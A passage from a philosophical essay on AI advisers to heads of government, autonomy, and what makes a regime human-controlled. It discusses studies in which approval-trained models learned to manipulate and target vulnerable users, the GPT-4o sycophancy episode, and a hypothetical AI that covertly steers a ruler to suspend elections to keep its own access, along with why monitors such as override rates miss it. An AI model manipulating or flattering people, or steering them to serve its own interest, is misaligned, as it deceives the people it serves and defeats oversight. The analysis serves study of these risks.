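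An alien purpose therefore matters mainly because it predicts what the adviser will do next, not because it makes a conviction fail to be the ruler's own. An adviser with a plan will keep selecting, repeating and correcting until the plan succeeds, and will do the same on the next question that affects its interests.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

In drift by flattery, nobody has a plan for the ruler, so on Garnett's account he is not subject to a foreign will. Graff thinks such unplanned influence is common online, and that this is a reason not to define harmful influence by anyone's intention. Whether a company can have intentions of its own is disputed, and its employees may each be able to say truthfully that they never intended the result. Attributing intentions to an algorithm is even more controversial.

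Graff discusses a proposal by Pepp and others that manipulation does not require intent. They hold that a feature of a person or a machine can manipulate someone only if it exists partly because it tends to influence people in that way. In Graff's example, a friend happens to invite Alice to a concert when she is feeling insecure. He is not manipulating her, because he would have sent the message anyway, but the site that showed her an advertisement for the concert may be manipulating her. Graff objects that the outputs of such systems are often impossible to explain. He proposes treating the harm as a kind of negligence, just as a company that exposes people to asbestos does wrong whether or not it wants them to fall ill.

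This explains what the developers did wrong, but Pepp's proposal is more useful for judging the ruler's conviction because it focuses on why the AI praised him. The AI did so because praise had earned approval in training, regardless of what was happening in the provinces.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward was approval from simulated users, who asked for such things as emotional support, travel bookings and advice. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, though the researchers had not told them to. One told a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week.

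In another test, only 2% of the simulated users were open to such tactics. The models learned to identify and target those users while behaving well with everybody else. Further safety training and using another model to filter out bad examples helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The researchers had made some of the simulated users easy to exploit, so the experiment shows what training on approval can lead to, but not how often. A similar but milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which weakened the signal that had been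 limiting flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that users still reward this kind of behaviour. The result with the 2% is especially worrying for a head of government, because a developer could test an adviser on thousands of ordinary users and miss that it treats an anxious leader quite differently.

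### What an AI adviser adds

An AI may know the ruler in great detail from two years of his conversations, including the ones he had late at night. Graff mentions a Facebook document, leaked in 2017, which described how the company could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt stressed, anxious or worthless. Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. Such knowledge differs from a human's only in degree, since Tigellinus also studied what his master feared, and a parent knows a child better than most advisers know anyone. The difference may also be small, because tailoring arguments to the listener hardly helped in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, though those models had only brief conversations to work with. A clearer difference is that Nero could study Seneca in return. He knew what his tutor owned, whom he loved and what he was afraid of, while the ruler knows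 almost nothing of that kind about his AI.

Constant presence is also a difference of degree. A minister has to sleep, quarrels with colleagues and goes home to his family, while an AI can answer at three in the morning, when nobody else is there to disagree with it. But parents spend even more time with a small child. Constant presence also lets an adviser influence the ruler in smaller steps, because an adviser who sees the ruler every day has less need to hurry.

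Optimisation towards a target is harder to classify, because it also happens among humans. Courtiers who please the king keep their places and the others soon lose theirs, so courts tend to produce flatterers. Advertisers and political parties test their messages too. AI training does this with far more examples and can find tactics that no human thought of or would recognise. A human flatterer may also hold back out of shame, or out of fear that a war will reach his own estate, but these concerns influence training on approval only if they affect the score.

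Ordinary upbringing mostly has no single aim. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, criticises the claim that customs and designed choices influence people in essentially the same way. He compares customs to the streets of an old city, which nobody planned as a whole. They grew as many people responded to their circumstances, and people can keep adjusting them. The ruler's childhood was similar. His history teacher admired democracy, his priest perhaps distrusted it and his father complained about every government. Because they wanted different things, he had to work out some of his views for himself. A child whose parents, school and church all worked towards one conviction, and corrected every departure from it, would be much closer to the steered ruler. Many people would call that indoctrination, even without an AI.

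One AI system can also advise many rulers, and its copies may make the same mistake with all of them at once because they share the same training. One human precedent is the Thirty Years' War, when Jesuit confessors advised the emperor, the duke of Bavaria and the king of France. But the confessors were different men who answered to different princes, and they often disagreed about the war.

When the same AI advises several governments, it could be harder for anyone to find out that something has gone wrong. It does not make any one ruler's conviction less his own, since what the AI tells his neighbours doesn't change how he came to hold it. But Koralus warns that when a central system influences each person differently, people lose the shared experience that would let them notice and discuss what it is doing. Each head of government would see only his own conversations, and the system might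 give each of them different reasons for the same conclusion. Nero's courtiers, by contrast, could watch Seneca and compare what he told different people. If a ruler asks a neighbouring government whether it also expects a civil war, and its analysts use the same AI, he may hear his own adviser's forecast again and mistake it for independent confirmation.

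## When a regime counts as human-controlled

A neighbouring government about to sign a treaty with the ruler wants to know whether people still run his country and, if so, which people. It may not care whether his convictions are his own. "Human-controlled" can mean that a human makes the final decisions, that the regime serves human aims, or that humans could change its course. In most governments so far, these have gone together often enough for one phrase to cover all three, but a regime with an AI adviser can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

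### Deciding, serving and being able to stop

If "human-controlled" means that a human decides, the ruler's regime qualifies in all five cases, because no decree takes effect until he signs it. This standard is easy to check but very low. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person can take part in a process without controlling anything important, for example if he only presses a button when a light comes on. They are writing mainly about weapons that choose their own targets. The ruler does much more than press a button, since he thinks about the decree and argues for it, but under covert steering he does so with material that the AI has prepared.

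A regime can serve human aims without a human making its decisions. Suppose the citizens of a small country wrote down what they wanted from a government, left an AI to carry it out, and never checked on it again. If the AI was faithful, the regime would serve their aims even though no human signed its decrees. In covert steering, by contrast, a human signs every decree, but the decrees serve the AI's aim of keeping its access to the state's computers.

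Whether the regime is human-controlled also depends on whose aims count, and from what date. By the time the ruler signs the decree, he wants to suspend the elections, so it serves his present aim. It conflicts only with what he wanted two years earlier and with the present aims of citizens who hoped to vote.

Humans could change course if some of them have the means to reverse a policy and are able to use those means, whether or not they are doing so. A parliament might let an AI run the railways for ten years without intervening and still be able to take back control in an afternoon. The ruler can legally revoke his decree at any time. But if the AI would notice his second thoughts and talk him out of them every time, his legal power does little to make a change possible, and the chance of one depends on judges, generals and voters.

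*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of all three meanings. It criticizes people who warn about losing control to AI for rarely explaining what control is, and defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then attain them reliably. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, since wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over it. People in control must also be able to replace their goals when circumstances change. Chin and colleagues add that one always has to ask who is in control and at what level. The covertly steered ruler may have full control over how his officials carry out the decree, including its date and wording, but very little over whether suspending elections is his goal.

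This definition is unusual because it treats the choice of goals as part of control. Chin and colleagues list ways AI can interfere with that choice, such as recommendation systems that radicalise people. But the definition includes no criterion for when a goal that someone has adopted counts as one that he set. The flattered ruler and the steered ruler both have a goal and achieve it. We need something like the theories of autonomy to decide whether they set it.

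### Dictators, coalitions and a spectrum

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three things AI systems might do to people if they seized power. They might hold illegitimate power over people (domination), deprive them of the capacity to build good lives (incapacitation), or replace them in making the decisions that shape civilisation (disenfranchisement). Disenfranchisement is the closest of these to a loss of human control over a regime. It comes in degrees, so people can keep some power and still be largely disenfranchised. But on Bales's account, humans can play a central role without many of them taking part, since he counts both democratic consultation and "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence.

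By this definition, the ruler's country is not disenfranchised in any of the five cases. In a footnote, Bales considers AI systems that influence civilisation indirectly by shaping people's preferences and beliefs. He takes the idea from the political theorist Steven Lukes, who counted influencing what other people want as a way of exercising power. Bales says this would not be disenfranchisement, but that it raises similar issues and much of his discussion applies to it.

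An AI that rules through a man's convictions is worth distinguishing from one that commands the army directly, because it has to start again with his successor if he dies or loses office. But as long as the ruler stays convinced, his decrees may be exactly the ones the AI would have issued itself.

Domination seems to fit covert steering better. In Bales's sense, one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. He adds that this need not disempower anyone. A good basketball coach has great power over the players but uses it with their consent and for their benefit. The ruler consented to advice, but the AI uses its power over him for its own benefit, so it plausibly dominates him even though it has not disenfranchised humanity.

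In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), RAND Corporation researchers Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux try to measure how much humans still decide. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if the group always adopts whatever all the coalition's members prefer. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

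For example, a cabinet of five that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each way of choosing three ministers from five. If the ruler begins to overrule his cabinet, the only minimal decisive coalition is the ruler alone. Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state of lost agency as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. An ordinary dictatorship already has this structure, so it also matters who belongs to the coalition. In all five cases, the coalition in the ruler's country contains one human and no AI.

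RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) discusses three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. Fewer humans may take part in decisions, AI systems may join the groups that decide, or AI systems may shape which options reach the humans, which is called agenda control. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people do not know about the options that the AI has excluded. Suppose the ruler could hold a vote everywhere, suspend it everywhere, or hold it everywhere except in two violent provinces. He would like the partial vote best and a full suspension second. If the AI wants a full suspension, it can get one by leaving the partial vote out of its briefing. The ruler then freely chooses the full suspension, because he prefers it to the only other option he has seen.

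Selected evidence works in much the same way, except that the AI leaves out reasons instead of options. With covert steering, the AI need not leave out anything. The ruler may see all three options and rank full suspension first because the AI has changed his ranking. He is still the only member of the decisive coalition and his agenda is complete, so counting coalitions and options would not reveal the AI's influence without a record of how he acquired his preferences.

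One warning sign Boudreaux suggests, how often humans override an AI's recommendations, has a similar weakness. A ruler who has heard both sides and changed his mind may not override the AI for months, and neither will a steered ruler, who already wants whatever it recommends next. The flattered ruler has nothing to override either, because his adviser follows him. A falling override rate might therefore mean that the AI is leading the ruler, following him, or giving him correct advice.

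Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts it is worth sorting such cases into human and AI rule. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, she draws a grid. One axis shows who holds the concentrated power, from humans to AIs, and the other shows how it arises, from somebody seeking it to nobody planning it. She expects that treating human and AI power as a "messy spectrum" will usually be more useful than insisting on a strict line between them. She also does not find it obvious that concentrated human power is better than concentrated AI power.

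Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) goes further and tentatively argues that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Its reasons include that current AI systems are kinder and more honest than most people, and that the humans most willing to seize a country are likely to be worse than average. It acknowledges that training must have at least partly failed for an AI to seize power, and it describes its conclusions as rough. Even someone who rejects them can accept that calling a regime "human-controlled" doesn't imply that it is good.

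A spectrum suits borderline cases, but a single spectrum from human to AI rule can obscure important differences between regimes. One ruler might make every decision himself, but in the interest of an AI that steers him, in a country whose supreme court could overturn his decrees next week. Another might have delegated everything to an AI that faithfully serves his people and that nobody can switch off. Both regimes would fall somewhere in the middle, but the neighbouring government should deal with them differently. In the first country it can send its evidence to the court, while in the second it has to persuade the AI.

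### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a more exact account of human control by extending guidance control to people who act through machines. Guidance control is Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a responsible person act from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is his own. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that a "system" in this framework includes the people, laws and institutions around the technology. The ruler, his AI and his ministries can therefore count as one system that produces decrees.

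Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts. They explain "respond" with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if he would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, a system tracks something only if it would have behaved differently had that thing been different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf, so it was tracking the snow.

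The condition requires the system to track human reasons, but it does not specify whose, and the reasons may be bad. For example, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, still controls it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one human, among those who design or use the system, to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. They compare a system without such a person to someone who acts after brainwashing, whose behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons.

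In covert steering, the government follows the ruler's reasons closely. If he stopped believing that lives come before electoral deadlines, he would withdraw the decree. He is human, so the government responds to human reasons, as the tracking condition requires. But the AI spent two years producing those reasons. A government that wrote every newspaper in the country could likewise obey every opinion poll. The tracking condition is too easy to meet if a system can supply the reasons it then follows.

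The requirement to track facts solves part of this problem. The steered ruler expects a civil war whether or not one is coming, so the government fails to track the danger, as the program failed to track the wolves. But the AI could leave his forecast accurate and change only how much the risk matters to him. Suppose he correctly believes that a vote carries a one in ten risk of war, and over two years he comes to feel that no election is worth such a risk. He would call the vote if the risk disappeared or if he returned to his old values. The government therefore tracks both the facts and his reasons, even though he still issues the decree the AI steered him toward.

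Tracing looks more promising, because it comes from the requirement that a mechanism be the person's own, which Kozlovski says takes account of manipulation and brainwashing. The steered ruler cannot satisfy the tracing condition, because he does not understand what his adviser is doing. But someone else can, such as an engineer at the company that built the AI who knows that it steers heads of government and accepts that people could blame her for this. The decrees then trace back to her understanding, and humans other than the ruler may control the regime in a real sense.

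Excluding every reason that the system helped to produce would be too strict a repair to the tracking condition. It would exclude even the reasons the AI gave the ruler in open argument, and ministers have always given rulers reasons. The condition has to separate acceptable ways of producing reasons from unacceptable ones, and philosophers of autonomy disagree about how to do that. Any definition of human control in terms of human reasons therefore takes a position in their dispute.

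Kozlovski raises the further difficulty that people's reasons, once weighed, may not favour any single option. If the ruler cares about both peace and elections, and neither clearly outweighs the other, holding the vote and delaying it are both reasonable. An AI with an interest in delay could then settle the decision with a very slight push. The decree would still rest on a good human reason, but the AI's interest would have decided which reason prevailed.

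### Autonomy without control, and control without autonomy

A ruler can give up control autonomously. Suppose he spends a year studying how well an AI governs, hears every objection, concludes that his people would be better off if it made all his decisions, and signs them over. The choice can be his own on the endorsement, historical and reasons-responsive accounts. After that, no human makes the regime's decisions. The regime may still serve human aims, and whether humans could change its course depends on the terms he signed. Bales allows, in another footnote, that if AI systems carried out humanity's plan after humans had died out, humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. The ruler directs his country in that sense at most. The AI is carrying out his plan, but he cannot correct it unless he kept the power to do so.

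Suppose a human movement has indoctrinated a ruler. It took him in at the age of twelve, kept other opinions from him and punished his doubts until he had none, and thirty years later it put him in office. Most historical accounts of autonomy imply that his political convictions are not his own, since they make no exception for human manipulators. Yet humans run his regime in every sense. The movement's leaders decide what he will believe, his policies serve their aims, and they could change the movement's position tomorrow. The neighbouring government should negotiate with them. So a finding that a ruler's convictions are not his own cannot show that an AI controls his regime.

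In drift by flattery, the ruler's convictions may not be his own, but no one else's aim has replaced his. The AI has no goal concerning elections, and there is no hidden power behind the decree. This seems to be an example of Chin and colleagues' general point that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. If the flattery distorts what the ruler hears about the provinces, he becomes less able to achieve the peace he wants, and nobody else becomes more able to achieve anything.

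A leader can also have convictions entirely his own and no control, like the figurehead in Finnveden's example, whom AIs leave in place because it is convenient.

Autonomy and control therefore do not imply each other, but the ruler's autonomy can still matter a great deal for control, depending on how many other people must cooperate with his policies. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, observe that heads of state have always relied on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them. Loyal AI systems could let a ruler carry out his will without these people. If a decree needs the cooperation of forty officials, they could still resist an AI that has captured the ruler's mind. If the ruler has replaced them with machines that obey him, an AI that steers him also controls the state. As obedient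 AI systems replace officials, human control depends more on whether the ruler's convictions are his own.

### What the accounts of autonomy imply for the label

Under an endorsement account, a regime very easily counts as human-controlled. The ruler's approval is enough for a human to have decided in all five cases. If "human aims" means aims that a human endorses, the decree also serves human aims, because the AI's aim became a human one when the ruler adopted it. The forum post *Human empowerment in an AI society* defines disempowerment as a loss of causal influence by humans or by values that humans endorse. On that definition, a purely structural view of endorsement implies that covert steering disempowers nobody, because a human fully endorses the values behind the decree. The ruler's endorsement does not show whether humans could change course, though a wholehearted ruler is presumably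 less likely to try.

Historical accounts of autonomy lead to a stricter use of the label "human-controlled". If the AI bypassed the ruler's judgement, a human decides only in the formal sense that he signs the decrees. Whether the regime serves human aims then depends on the aims he had before the influence began, or on those he would keep after learning how he acquired them. Covert steering probably fails by either standard. But a bad history counts equally against a ruler indoctrinated by a human movement, and his regime is still human-controlled. Historical accounts can therefore show that a regime's aims are not the ruler's own, but not whether they belong to other humans or to an AI.

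On a reasons-responsive account, what matters is whether the decree would change if the facts did. This is close to asking whether the regime could change course, which is hard for a government that fails to notice peace in its provinces. However, responsiveness is better evidence that a government is good than that humans control it, because an AI can respond to reasons too. An AI that had taken over all decisions might respond to facts about hunger, disease and war better than any cabinet has, and might even serve people's aims, without any human deciding or being able to stop it.

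Relational accounts bear most directly on whether humans could change course, because they look at the people around the ruler. A minister who can contradict him may also be able to help remove him. Oshana's version also affects the claim that a human decides. If power in practice counts, an AI that supplies everything the ruler knows may share the decision with him, even if only he signs it. But these accounts concern the ruler's autonomy, and a country can correct itself without an autonomous ruler. He might lack autonomy by Oshana's standard because he sits alone with his AI every night, while the courts and the army remain ready to enforce the constitution against him.

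### A test of dependence

Another approach is to ask what the policy depends on, rather than whose convictions they are. This means changing either the AI's aim or the ruler's earlier values, keeping the other fixed, and seeing whether the policy changes. If only the change in the AI's aim alters the policy, the AI controls it. If only the change in the ruler's values does, the ruler controls it. If both do, they share control.

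In covert steering, suppose the ruler's own party, rather than the opposition, had promised to cut off the AI's access to the state's computers. The AI would then have aimed for an opposition victory, and the same ruler would probably have become convinced over the two years that the vote had to go ahead. Now suppose the AI has its original aim, but the ruler came to office caring about procedure above all. A capable AI would have argued that violence makes a fair election impossible instead of talking about lives, and he would have signed the same decree for a different reason.

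The table shows the likely results for all five cases. "The AI's aim" here means what the AI wants to happen to the elections, if anything.

| Case | Change the AI's aim | Change the ruler's earlier values |
|---|---|---|
| Open argument | Same policy, because the AI presents both sides whatever it wants | Policy may change |
| Selected evidence | Policy probably changes with the conclusion that the selection favours | Policy may change |
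| Drift by flattery | Nothing to change, because the AI has no aim about elections | Policy changes if his first leaning does |
| Covert steering | Policy changes | Same policy, if the AI can adapt |
| Requested change | Nothing to change, unless the AI prompted the request | Policy probably changes |

The results can also be a matter of degree. In the illustration with sixty steering conversations, the ruler's starting view ended up with about 4.6% of the weight and the AI's target with the other 95.4%. A change in the AI's target would therefore have moved the outcome about 21 times as far as an equal change in his starting view.

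The test improves on tracking because it looks at the ruler's values before the AI influenced them, so the AI cannot pass by following reasons it produced. It also separates control from ownership. In drift by flattery, the policy still depends on the ruler's own first leaning, so he controls it even if the resulting conviction is no longer his own. Conversely, an AI might argue honestly but keep convincing forgeries ready in case the ruler chose to hold the election. No change in his values would then have altered the outcome, while the opposite aim in the AI would have produced the opposite policy. The AI would therefore have controlled whether there was an election, even though the ruler made the decision himself.

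The test treats the ruler's earlier values as a fixed starting point and does not account for where he got them. The indoctrinated ruler's policies depend on his earlier values, but those came from the movement. If an AI had tutored the ruler since childhood, he might have no earlier values to vary.

The test also stops at the AI, whose aim may come from somewhere else. If a foreign intelligence service gave the adviser its instructions, changing the AI's aim means changing what some foreign officials want. The regime is then under human control, but that would do little to reassure the ruler's citizens. To find out who controls a policy, one has to repeat the test on whoever set the AI's aim.

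Neither variation changes the facts in the provinces or what anyone could do later. The ruler who asked the AI to remove his doubts passes the test, because the policy depended on his values when he asked. But he may no longer be able to respond if the violence ends. To test that, one would have to add a third variation, in which the militias disarm after he signs the decree, and see whether it stays in force.

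The two changes also have no common scale. A slight shift in the AI's interests might matter more than a slight shift in the ruler's respect for elections, but nobody can say when the two shifts are equally large. The illustration could give a figure of 21 only because it put both views on the same line.

Finally, the test cannot be run directly, because nobody can live through the same two years twice. Researchers could approximate it by giving copies of an adviser to many simulated rulers, some who love elections and some who find them a nuisance, and telling only some of the copies that the result would affect them. This would be one form of the evaluations that Moon and Boudreaux recommend, which would measure AI systems' effects on human decision-making as well as their capabilities. But an adviser that behaved well with simulated rulers might still behave badly with a real one.

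### The promises of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" he wants international agreement on. The first is that AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are that governments and the public hear about the risks, that independent experts can check how developers manage them, and that the public can be confident AI is used for good.

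The first guardrail requires that AI serve human aims and that people be able to change course, but it takes those aims as given. A covertly steered ruler would sincerely say that his adviser does what he wants, and he would see no reason to step in. The independent experts would be more useful, since they might examine the adviser without having talked to it every night for two years. Burnham worried mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction, which may explain why he did not discuss convictions. A government could follow his principle to the letter while an AI formed the convictions of the people exercising control.

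A few days earlier, leaders of AI companies had argued in public about whether people should ever hand over power to AI. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) described a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

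Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report (Castro, 2026), quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to a second Axios report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

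This dispute is about the ruler who knowingly gives up power and retires to his garden. People can refuse to step aside, hand over power or surrender, but the steered ruler never knowingly does any of these. Castro separates whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work, analysis and decision-making. An adviser that forms a ruler's convictions can be permissible on both questions, because it only analyses and the ruler still governs. Amodei comes closest to the problem by mentioning self-determination, which a person can lose without giving it away, but does not explain in the quoted remarks what would count as losing it.

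The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, an essay on AI and American democracy, argues that AI is democratically legitimate only on two conditions. The first is that decisions involving AI stay under identifiable human authority and are open enough for people to contest. The second is that schools teach Americans to use AI without surrendering their own judgement. The second condition reflects the idea that human authority is worth less if the person holding it has stopped thinking for himself. But the essay proposes to protect judgement through schooling, which would not reach a head of government who has already left school.

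Burnham wants elected governments to shape the future of AI, and Amodei wants it to answer to democratic processes, so both ask for more than a human in charge. Bales likewise distinguishes a cruel dictator losing control of a society from a democracy losing it. When the ruler signs his decree, citizens lose their regular means of changing course, whether he was steered, flattered or honestly persuaded. After open argument, his conviction may be his own and the policy may depend on his values alone. If one human is enough, the regime could hardly be under firmer human control, even though the dissident he imprisoned and everyone else who had meant to vote can no longer remove the ruler.
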